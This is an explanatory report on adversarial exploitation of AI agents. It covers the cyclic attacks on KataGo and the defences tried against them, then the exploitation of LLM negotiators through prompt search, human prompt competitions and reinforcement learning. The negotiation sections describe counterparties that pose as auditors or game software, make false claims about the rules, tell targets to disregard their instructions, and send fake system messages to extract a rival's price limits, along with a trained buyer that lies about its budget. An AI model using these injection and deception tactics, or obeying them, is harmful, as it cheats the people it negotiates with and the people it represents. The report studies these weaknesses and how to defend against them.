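The attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateur Go players, but amateurs beat the attacker. This relation is *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker's losses to amateurs are the best evidence that it exploits a specific flaw in KataGo, because an attacker that was better at Go would beat amateurs too.

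Self-play did not remove KataGo's weakness with the ring because a copy of KataGo misjudges the ring in the same way as the original, so neither learns to attack it or loses for building one. Earlier work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that a single ranking should describe the strongest players well. That implied self-play would remove the worst weaknesses as a program improved. Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before, although many players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019.

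The trained attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played. These win rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search simulated KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

People transferred the exploit to other Go programs much better than the attacker's network did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have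 since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. These players had learned an idea they could adapt to each opponent, which the attacker's network could not do.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened network, and the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the exploit.

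In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again on later networks, along with two other defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program. Where a new attacker started from an earlier one, the last column of the table includes the computing used to train the earlier one.

| Target | New attacker | Target's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as share of target's |
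|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic, last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic, from an early attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
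| Nine rounds of hardening | Cyclic, from an early attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first five rows concern the official KataGo networks. By May 2024 these networks had trained on cyclic positions for almost a year and a half, and Wu had added examples from the latest attacks. New attackers still won most of their games at 4,096 visits. The attackers' win rate rose from 47% to 75% over that year, but the attackers had changed too, so the rise does not mean the training made KataGo weaker.

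One adversary found a new attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a position where KataGo must then take one stone back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position of the whole board, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. A group that KataGo had as good as captured then survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the forbidden points as part of its input. As KataGo searches more, this attack loses effectiveness faster than the cyclic ones.

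For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the target and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the target trained until it reliably beat the latest attacker, which it faced in 18% of its training games. The attacker then trained against the improved target. With modest search, each new target beat its predecessors' attackers more than 95% of the time, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of its games against the ninth target at 65,536 visits.

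A fairer test uses an attacker from outside the training loop. The researchers took an early version of the original attacker, from before it had discovered the cyclic exploit, and trained it against the final target. It found its own cyclic attack and won 81% of its games when the target used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore given the target some protection, at least when it searches a lot. They had also made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66% of its games against the hardened version with equal search.

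The third defence replaced the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might be why KataGo misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a new cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

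The 467% in the last row makes that attack weaker evidence of a flaw, because anyone who uses as much computing as the target's makers did can expect to get an equally good player, which wins half its games without any exploit. But nearly all of that computing went into training the original attacker. The additional training took about 410 days on a single graphics processor, less than the 563 needed for the transformer program, and the games show the same kind of ring.

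In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report better results for a network that combines the two designs. It lowered what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games of the original attacker and did not train a new attacker. All the hardened KataGo networks would do well on such a test.

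Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes much less computing than finding it. In their nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. But protection against one ring does not extend to the next, which may be larger or have a different group of stones inside, differences that hardly matter to a human player. The researchers suggest training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or letting the target keep learning while under attack, in which case it would no longer be fixed.

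### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving. According to its training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games, and a larger network released in April 2026 is the strongest with a reliable rating. In the summer of 2026, the project also released a transformer network. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that this network misreads complicated fights less often. The announcement does not mention cyclic attacks, and the experiment with the vision transformer gives little reason to expect the new design alone to stop them.

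Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved." Hand-made examples cannot cover every combination of ring size, number of empty points around each group and kinds of eyes. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so the resources needed to attack the 2026 networks are unknown.

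In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he also had five hours per game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and he won the second game by keeping the open area small and protecting his lead. Shin won through good play and a head start, and the size of that head start shows how far ahead KataGo remains in even games.

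### What carries over to bargaining

The method used to train the Go attackers carries over most directly to negotiation. An attacker can practice without limit against a frozen negotiator, just as against a frozen Go program, and strong results against ordinary opponents don't rule out an exploit that takes little effort to find. A firm that tests its negotiator against typical customers, or against copies of the negotiator, is relying on the kind of test that KataGo had passed for years before adversarial policies beat it.

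Non-transitivity also helps identify exploitation in bargaining, where a high profit may just reflect skill. If a trained counterparty earns much more than an untrained one from a particular target, but no more from anyone else, it has probably found a flaw in that target. The strongest Facebook agent fits this pattern, since its large gain against the frozen model disappeared against people.

An attacker in a negotiation needs a different goal from one in Go. In Go, making the opponent lose is the same as winning. In a negotiation, an attacker that only wants the target to do badly can refuse every deal, which reveals nothing about the target. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this problem in a coin-collecting game, where such an attacker reduced every target's score to zero by collecting no coins. A method that rules out this kind of sabotage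 exposed real weaknesses. In a cooperative cooking game, for example, one target relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. A bargaining attacker rewarded for its own profit avoids the problem because it also gets nothing when talks fail.

Hidden information makes the attack harder in negotiation. A Go attacker sees the whole board and can run a copy of the target to predict its next move. A counterparty with a copy of the same language model still lacks the target's instructions and reservation price, so its simulations will be less accurate. It can make up for this by practising against many plausible instructions or by learning from real deals. The win rates of 3.5% and 6.1% against unfamiliar programs suggest how much less effective an attack can be when it is based on wrong assumptions about the target, although Pelrine's wins suggest that a person who understands the exploit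 can restore much of its effectiveness.

The passing exploit was easy to patch because Go has exact rules, so a program can check whether a pass might change the result. The closest equivalent for a negotiator is a check that rejects any price worse than its reservation price. Such a check cannot establish whether a price above that limit is good, because that depends on what the other side would have paid.

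Language also gives an attacker far more options than the 361 points of a Go board. The opponents that Wang, Politi and colleagues optimized for their trading games mostly used ordinary negotiating talk, such as claims of urgency, appeals to procedure and plausible constraints. This is harder for a filter to catch than odd behavior like a blocker lying on the ground. Some of these messages led targets to accept a loss they could have avoided without giving anything up. A negotiator could ignore messages and look only at prices, much like the runner that could not see its opponent. But it would then miss what honest partners tell it, and that runner did worse against ordinary blockers.

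Unlike a Go player, who loses the game by resigning, a negotiator can walk away and keep its outside option. That option limits a target's losses only if the target walks away. The frozen 2017 model could have done so, but it reached agreement with its strongest opponent more often than with any other.

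## Searching over prompts for a counterparty that profits

Language models often agree to deals that are worse for them than no deal when the other side has the right prompt. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find such prompts, trying at most about 60 per target agent and game. The counterparty was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its written instructions, without retraining any model.

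One of the six target agents was GPT-5.2, the same model as the counterparty, so the two sides had the same abilities and differed only in their prompts and roles. The optimized side still earned nearly twice as much in the main bargaining game as it had before the search.

### How the search works

Both sides start with a short prompt that contains the rules of the game, the agent's role, its private cost or value, and the format for making an offer. It tells the agent to maximize its own payoff and mentions that it doesn't need to reveal private information. The target agent keeps this prompt throughout. The counterparty's prompt goes through five rounds of the following loop:

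1. The search writes three variants of each prompt in its current pool. The variants change how the counterparty talks but keep the format of its offers.
2. A counterparty with each new prompt plays a number of episodes, or complete negotiations, against the target agent.
3. The search ranks the new prompts by the counterparty's average profit.
4. The best four become the pool for the next round.

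The best prompt in the last pool defines the optimized counterparty.

The loop comes from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that make a chatbot produce content it should refuse. Such methods usually need a second language model to judge each attempt. In a negotiation, the search can score each attempt by its profit instead. A lie that earns more than a fair offer stays in the pool, and nobody has to decide beforehand which messages count as manipulation.

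Four prompts with three variants each make 12 candidates per round, or 60 over five rounds. A search that starts from a single prompt has smaller first rounds, so it produces only 48 candidates. Wang and colleagues don't state how many episodes each candidate played. At 20 episodes each, 60 candidates would take 1,200 negotiations of at most ten turns, fewer than the 4,086 practice conversations that Facebook's researchers used in 2017.

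The missing number matters because profits can vary a lot between episodes. Suppose a prompt earns 60 in about two-thirds of its negotiations and nothing in the rest. Its average over five episodes would typically differ from its true average by about 13, so a worse prompt could easily rank above it. The published procedure also drops the old prompts after each round, even if they earned more than their variants. A longer or more careful search might therefore find stronger counterparties. But choosing a prompt that got lucky during the search does not inflate the final figures, because they come from 20 new episodes.

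### Splitting 100 when each side has costs of 30

In the first game, ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100. The classic version allows one offer, but here both players can make proposals for up to ten turns. Each has a private cost of 30, so a player who gets 50 has a surplus of 20, and a deal creates a total surplus of 40. If they don't agree, both get 0.

| Target agent | Counterparty's profit before search | After search | Gain | Target's surplus after search |
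|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 | −13.10 |

Before the search, the counterparty got a roughly even split from every target. Afterwards it earned 65 from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. To earn 65, it must have received 95 of the 100, leaving the target with 5. After its cost of 30, the target lost 25, whereas refusing would have left it at 0. The results did not vary, so this happened in all 20 episodes.

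Each deal creates a total surplus of 40, and each failure creates nothing. In the first five rows, the counterparty's profit and the target's surplus after the search add up to 40, so every episode must have ended in a deal. For GPT-5.2 they add up to only 26, so it seems to have agreed in 26/40 of the episodes, or 65%. Its average loss of 13.1, divided by 0.65, is about 20 per deal, which corresponds to a split near 90 to 10. Wang and colleagues do not report the deal rate or the loss per deal. Both are inferred from the averages, and the spread of the counterparty's profits fits them well.

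So GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the time and otherwise accepted terrible terms. The counterparty's profit doesn't show this. Against a perfectly rational target, a counterparty could ask for 69, leave the target 31, and earn 39 every time. It earned 39.1 from GPT-5.2 by asking for much more and sometimes getting no deal. The search scores these two outcomes about the same, but the target gains 1 in the first and loses 13 in the second.

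Which model looks most robust therefore depends on whether robustness is measured by the counterparty's gain or the target's loss. The counterparty gained least against GPT-5.2, but Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost far less. The target's surplus is the better measure of whether an agent is safe to deploy.

### The other three games

In the first-price auction, two bidders each submit one sealed bid for an item worth 30 to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In bilateral trade, the buyer values the good at 80 and the seller's cost is 40, as in the bicycle sale. In the provision-point game, called the joint project below, two players can fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. Each player privately commits an amount. If the commitments total at least 100, the project goes ahead. Otherwise, both players get their money back.

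The table shows the counterparty's average profit before and after the search, with the gain in brackets.

| Target agent | First-price auction | Bilateral trade | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.20 → 29.15 (+16.95) | 29.10 → 60.26 (+31.15) | 14.50 → 70.00 (+55.50) |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.49 → 20.49 (+6.00) | 25.65 → 48.75 (+23.10) | 21.00 → 45.50 (+24.50) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.80 → 24.05 (+17.25) | 24.55 → 48.50 (+23.95) | 17.25 → 39.00 (+21.75) |
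| GLM-4.6 | 9.15 → 27.60 (+18.45) | 24.80 → 45.25 (+20.45) | 16.00 → 37.75 (+21.75) |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.45 → 27.35 (+22.90) | 19.68 → 40.50 (+20.82) | 19.75 → 30.00 (+10.25) |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.62 → 16.80 (+9.18) | 17.85 → 36.75 (+18.90) | 16.50 → 31.30 (+14.80) |

The counterparty gained in all 24 cases. In the trading examples that Wang and colleagues print, it is a buyer who wants to rent a graphics processor for a day, and its profit is 80 minus the price. The small spread of the results suggests that every episode ended in a sale. If so, subtracting the buyer's average profit from 80 gives the average price. GPT-OSS-120B sold for about 20, half its cost of 40. Qwen3-32B and MiniMax-M2.5 sold for about 31, GLM-4.6 for 35 and Kimi-K2 for just under 40. Only GPT-5.2, at about 43, covered its cost on average, and it kept about 3 of the total surplus of 40.

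In the joint project, GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 in every episode for something worth 70 to it, while the counterparty paid nothing. In the auction, the optimized counterparty did GPT-OSS-120B no direct harm, because a losing bidder pays nothing and ends at 0. But the counterparty won an item worth 30 for less than 1 on average, which was only possible because GPT-OSS-120B bid almost nothing.

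In ultimatum bargaining, the same targets got close to half the surplus from the same model before the search changed the model's prompt. So in that game, at least, these losses don't come from poor negotiating in general.

### What the counterparties said

Wang and colleagues sorted the counterparties' messages into 21 groups across the four games by similarity of wording, then used a language model to label the groups, to see where the profits came from. Some groups contain common bargaining tactics, such as an extreme opening anchor, an invented deadline or a rival offer. In others, the counterparty claims a hard limit on what it can pay or repeatedly asks for the seller's lowest price. In one auction tactic, the counterparty suggests that both sides bid low, then submits a higher bid. Two groups contain ordinary fair dealing, such as an even split on the first turn.

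In many of the remaining messages, the counterparty poses as an auditor, a test supervisor or the software that runs the game. It makes false claims about how the game calculates the score, which bids the game allows or what penalty follows a refusal. In one case it told the target that the interface showed the two shares the wrong way round, so accepting 5 would mean receiving 95.

The researchers' own examples cast doubt on their claim that the counterparties did not primarily rely on prompt injection, in which an outsider disguises text as instructions that the model should follow. In 12 of the 21 groups, at least one printed message poses as an official notice or misdescribes how the game works. Six of those 12 groups include messages that directly tell the target to disregard its existing instructions or aims. All four examples in the main text come from the 12 groups.

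The count of groups does not show how many messages each contains, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often each tactic appeared or how much it earned. The size of the demands gives some indication. In the printed examples from ultimatum bargaining, a counterparty using ordinary anchoring asks for 70 to 76 of the 100, and every demand of 88 or more comes with a false notice. GPT-OSS-120B gave up 95 each time, and GPT-5.2's deals were near 90. Kimi-K2 gave up about 72 on average, which ordinary anchoring could explain. The worst losses therefore probably came from false notices, and the description of the tactics as normal negotiating talk fits the milder cases better.

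How we classify these messages affects what we should expect from a better negotiator. A claimed deadline concerns the speaker's own situation, and the listener usually can't check it. Sensible negotiators discount such claims and compare the offer with their reservation price. A false notice about scoring, however, contradicts rules already in the target's prompt. To resist it, the target needs to treat whatever the other side writes as a claim by an interested party, whatever its heading, and this doesn't require bargaining skill.

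Many of the notices also mention a benchmark or an evaluation. This was plausible because the targets really were in an experiment, and nothing in a game about splitting 100 suggests a real business. A seller working for an actual firm, with a product catalogue and a customer's name in its context, may be harder to convince that it is being tested. But the trading examples that use a fake price-compliance check from a marketplace would need little change to suit a real sale.

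### How firm the numbers are

The evaluation used 20 episodes per condition, which is enough for most targets because the gains are large and the results vary little. Wang and colleagues describe their 95% confidence intervals as intervals for the gain, but they appear to be intervals for the profit after the search. Against GPT-OSS-120B in ultimatum bargaining, the gain is 44.5 but the interval runs from 65 to 65. Against GPT-5.2, the gain is 18.85 but the interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92. Its centre is 39.10, which equals the profit before the search, 20.25, plus the gain. Subtracting 20.25 from the interval gives a rough range of 5 to 33 for the gain against GPT-5.2, so its size is quite uncertain.

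The study makes 24 comparisons, so a few could look significant by chance. Twenty of the gains remain significant under a strict correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by 24. The general pattern doesn't depend on the other four, which are the gains against GPT-5.2 in ultimatum bargaining and the auction, Qwen3-32B in the auction, and Kimi-K2 in the joint project.

The researchers report one optimized counterparty for each target and game. A second search might end with a different prompt and a different profit. The intervals don't cover this variation, and running more episodes wouldn't remove it. The ranking of the six models is therefore less certain than the finding that all of them are vulnerable.

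Each game also uses a single set of numbers. In ultimatum bargaining, the target's cost was 30 in every episode of the search and the final evaluation, so the search could settle on a demand that suited that value. A real seller's costs vary by product. A false notice that makes a target accept 5 out of 100 would presumably also work at a cost of 20 or 40, but a demand tuned to fall just within the target's limit at a cost of 30 would not.

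Finally, Wang and colleagues exclude episodes in which the software could not read an agent's output as a valid action. This is reasonable if such errors are random. But if strange messages from the counterparty made them more likely, the exclusion removed some of the search's failures, because those episodes might otherwise have ended without a deal.

The targets had only minimal prompts, so the experiment measures how exploitable these models are with basic instructions. In the three games where the targets' average surplus had been negative, adding short written rules to their prompts made it positive against the same counterparties.

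### Measuring against equilibrium

In the first-price auction, the counterparty earned 14.49 against Qwen3-32B before any optimization. If both bidders had known that the item was worth 30 to each, competition should have pushed the bids close to 30 and left almost no profit. The bidders here knew only their own values, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Qwen3-32B was already bidding too low.

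*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares what language models earn in auctions, markets and public goods games with the Nash equilibrium prediction. The equilibrium can be calculated exactly in these games. The paper also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. Even in simple games, the two sides together often get less than they could.

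This supports the idea that the search amplifies existing weaknesses, since an agent that concedes too much loses money even to opponents that weren't optimized to exploit it.

### A search over prompts done by people

A year before the automated search, 278 participants from more than 40 countries did something similar by hand, writing prompts for negotiating agents in a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). They first tested prompts in a practice environment by having their own agents bargain with each other over a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents then negotiated the price of a used table. After seeing how their agents had performed, participants had five days to revise their prompts in an improved practice environment. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated in three scenarios, the sale of a chair, a rental contract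 and a job contract. Every agent met every other agent in its round, for a total of 180,098 negotiations over the two rounds.

The participants wrote variants, tested them and kept what worked, much like the automated loop. But they faced many opponents rather than a single target, so a trick that beat one helped little unless it also beat many of the others. Besides profit, the judges scored the total value of the deals, the impression an agent left on its counterpart and the number of turns it took.

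All the agents ran on the same underlying model, so nearly every opponent shared its flaws. The agent that claimed the most value, Inject+Voss, exploited one of them. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), it sent a message that looked like a system instruction and asked the other agent to list its offers in advance, from opening to final. The message falsely promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. Once Inject+Voss knew roughly how far the other side would go, it questioned every offer that fell short of that. This removes a negotiator's main protection, the secrecy of its reservation price.

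Pungas, in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, recounts finding this prompt by trial and error. Trying to persuade other agents that they had already offered a good price did not work. Asking them to repeat their earlier offers often revealed something close to their limits, as did proposing slightly worse terms each time while adding absurd extras such as bags of chips. Pungas also writes that agents that had disclosed their preferences seemed to feel bound by them and kept to what they had revealed. Pungas works for Pactum, a company that sells automated negotiation, and gives no success rates for these tactics.

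Inject+Voss did not win the competition overall. The agents it faced rated their negotiations with it so poorly that it placed in the bottom 4% on that measure. A search that ranks prompts by profit alone would not count these ratings against it. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and to keep this analysis from its counterpart. In an earlier version of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues report that the best all-round agent, which used this approach, reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than 93% of its competitors. Better preparation can evidently raise profits considerably without any trick.

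Toughness alone did badly. One participant told an agent to lie, threaten and never show weakness, and MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it. Targets of the automated search nonetheless accept 5 out of 100, probably because of how the search selected its prompts. The participant started from an idea of what a tough negotiator sounds like, whereas the search dropped prompts that caused too many walkouts, because a failed negotiation earns nothing. The remaining prompts were often polite and official in tone. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes one of the researchers, Jared Curhan, on another possible reason for not walking away: a party with very poor alternatives may put up with bad treatment. That can't explain the ultimatum results, where walking away was the better alternative.

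Vaccaro and colleagues also had a language model rate each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and earned more on average, although they earned less in the multi-issue deals they closed. Agents with more dominant prompts got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. Facebook's 2017 agent had the same problem with human partners, who either gave it good terms or made no deal.

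Even so, the 157 participants who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant on average. Agents reached a deal in 75% of the negotiations over the table but only 68% of those over the chair. The researchers suggest that the later scenarios were more complex, but the table and the chair were both simple sales with only a price to settle, so the tougher prompts may have contributed. People may have paid more attention to the terms of their successful deals than to the deals they lost, a mistake that ranking prompts by average profit avoids.

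The evidence for this is thin because warmth and dominance predict little about any particular negotiation. Together they explained less than 1% of the variation in results in the earlier version of the paper. Prompts that mention empathy may also be more careful in other ways, so making a given prompt warmer would not necessarily raise its profits. An automated search can test whether it does by running the warmer version against the target.

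## Training the counterparty's model by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the counterparty's weights, whereas a search over prompts changes only its instructions. Reinforcement learning can therefore also adjust habits that are hard to put into words, such as how much to concede after a particular reply, but it takes many more negotiations than a prompt search. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer in about 30,000 negotiations with a frozen seller. Both sides started as the same model, and by the end the buyer was taking most of the surplus.

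### Scoring a purchase

The model was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which is mid-sized and open-weight. The two sides haggled over real Amazon products, 802 for training and 128 for testing. The buyer knew its budget B, the seller knew its cost C, and both knew the list price. The buyer moved first, and each side could send at most six messages. Each message contained private reasoning, a short remark to the other side, and a formal action such as an offer, an acceptance or a decision to quit. The software removed the reasoning before passing the message on.

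If the product sold at price P, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When the budget was above the seller's cost, the buyer's reward was its share of the total surplus, which was 1 if it paid exactly the cost and 0 if it paid its whole budget. In some scenarios the budget was below the cost, so no sale could benefit both sides, and any sale gave the buyer a negative reward, with a floor of −1. Failed talks earned 0 in either case, but a message in the wrong format or an offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

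Under this rule, a buyer gains no more by paying its full budget than by walking away. The untrained buyer usually opened with an offer close to its budget, so it had almost nothing to lose by asking for a much lower price.

### Comparing eight attempts at the same purchase

Liu and colleagues used *group-relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, an algorithm that judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. For a negotiating buyer it works as follows:

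1. The buyer negotiates for one product eight times, and chance makes the conversations differ.
2. The software scores each negotiation with the reward above.
3. It compares each score with the average of the eight.
4. It adjusts the buyer's weights so that the words the buyer wrote in better-than-average negotiations become more likely, and those in worse ones less likely. The seller's weights stay the same.

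Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give the comparison in step 3 as

A = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of the eight attempts earn 0.8, two earn 0.4 and four end without a deal. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The best attempts get a weight of about +1.5, the middling ones +0.3 and the failures −0.9. Facebook's 2017 agent compared each score with a running average over all its conversations, so an easy set of items could make mediocre bargaining look good. Comparing attempts at the same product avoids this.

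The reward formula uses the seller's cost, which a real attacker would not know. But for a given product, the cost only sets the scale of the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that scale. An attacker could instead train on its savings, B − P, and get nearly the same signal if it chose sensible penalties.

Training ran for 60 iterations, each covering 64 products, or 512 negotiations. Many versions of GRPO penalize a model for drifting away from its original behaviour. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero, so nothing pulled the buyer back towards its original way of writing, whereas the supervised updates in 2017 had done so.

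### A seller that cannot sell at a loss

The seller's instructions were to get the highest price it could and never to sell below cost. Language models don't always obey such instructions, so the software checked every reply and intercepted any that broke the cost limit.

This check ruled out the worst exploits the prompt search had found, in which sellers gave up goods for half of what they cost. Without it, the buyer would probably have learned to obtain such sales, because they would have earned the maximum reward. Even untrained models can obtain sales at a loss. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament between such models that included items for which no worthwhile deal existed. In 11.5% of the negotiations over those items with OpenAI's o3 as the buyer and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, as the seller, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss.

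Liu and colleagues argue that their check makes the buyer rely on genuine persuasion instead of "exploiting model-specific artifacts". This claims too much, because the check only stops the final price from falling below the seller's cost. A particular seller model might still name a lower minimum whenever the first offer is low, or accept anything a few dollars above cost, and a buyer can exploit either weakness without breaking the cost limit.

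### Four phases of training

In the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell sharply. It also stopped offering more than its budget within the first few iterations.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers became so low that the seller often refused to deal. Conversations grew longer, the share of successful negotiations fell to its lowest point, and the average reward stopped rising. A buyer that gets 90% of the surplus when it closes a deal, but closes only half the time, earns 0.45 on average, the same as one that always closes and gets 45%.

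The buyer raised its opening offers slightly between iterations 20 and 30, and the success rate recovered. From iteration 30 to 60 it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still succeeded.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. They take the growing length of conversations as a sign that the buyer was talking the seller down. However, their breakdown shows that where a deal was possible, conversations settled at a length below their earlier peak. Conversations stayed longer where no deal was possible, and there the extra talk can't have lowered any price. Something in the buyer's later moves must have improved, since low openings no longer caused deadlock. It may have been the wording or the size and timing of the concessions. A test in which the buyer made the same offers with neutral wording would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers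 don't report one.

### The same bottle of cologne before and after training

Liu and colleagues print two negotiations over a bottle of cologne from the test set. The list price is $70, the buyer's budget is $56 and the seller's cost is $23.24, so there is $32.76 of surplus to divide.

The untrained buyer opens at $50, and the seller counters at $60. The buyer then offers $56, adding that this is its maximum, and the seller accepts. The buyer's reward is 0, and the seller gets the entire surplus.

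The trained buyer opens at $10 and says that money is tight. The seller answers that it can't go below $30. The buyer offers $25, and the seller asks for $35. The buyer then offers $30 and falsely says it can't go higher. The seller accepts. The buyer's reward is (56 − 30) / 32.76, or about 0.79, and the seller keeps $6.76.

The seller had the same model, instructions and cost in both conversations. When the buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60. When the buyer opened at $10, the seller named $30 as its minimum, although it did not have to reveal one. The buyer's remaining messages only brought the price back to the number the seller had already named. In this example, at least, the opening offer mostly determined the price.

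The seller's private reasoning suggests why. The seller describes both $56 and $30 as a reasonable profit because it compares each offer with its own cost and doesn't estimate what the buyer might pay, so almost any price above cost seems acceptable.

### How much the buyer gained

The table compares three buyers on the test products, all facing the same frozen seller. GPT-5.4 used its high-reasoning setting.

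| Buyer | Average reward | Negotiations ending in a deal | Buyer's share of surplus in deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 closed deals equally often, so the difference between them comes from the prices they got. The untrained buyer also lost points by offering more than its budget in about 10% of negotiations.

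The comparison with GPT-5.4 favours the trained buyer, which practised against this seller throughout its training, while GPT-5.4 did not. Part of the gap therefore reflects what the buyer learned about this particular seller. Its reward fell to 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not trained against. Still, what it learned let a mid-sized model do far better against this seller than a frontier model could without practice.

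### A reward that favoured closing deals

Training on deal outcomes can also make an agent a softer negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations between two copies of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then used GRPO to train the models against a fixed GPT-4.1, with the Qwen3 models playing sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller.

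Imitation made the models tougher. On items where a worthwhile deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8%. The 14-billion-parameter model became so selective as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning undid both changes, lowering the buyer's share to 20.4% and raising the seller's deal rate to 99.0%.

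When no good deal existed, the 8-billion-parameter model sold at a loss in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward. Besides points for correct formatting and consistent offers, it gave the agent its share of the surplus after a good deal and nothing for either walking away or making a deal at a loss, so refusing a bad deal scored no better than accepting it. When no good deal exists, all eight attempts may therefore get the same score, which leaves GRPO with no signal to learn from. A habit of closing deals, which is rewarded on other items, can then spread to these items unchecked. The reward used by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because it deducts points for bad deals.

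The explanation accounts for only some of the lost surplus. For the 14-billion-parameter seller, closing more deals raised its average surplus per negotiation, which is what the reward measured. After reinforcement learning, it reached a deal in 99% of negotiations and took about 40% of the surplus in those deals, an average of 0.40 per negotiation. Before that, it reached a deal in 49%. Even if it had taken 68% of the surplus in those deals, the highest share reported for sellers in any price range at that stage, its average would have been only 0.34.

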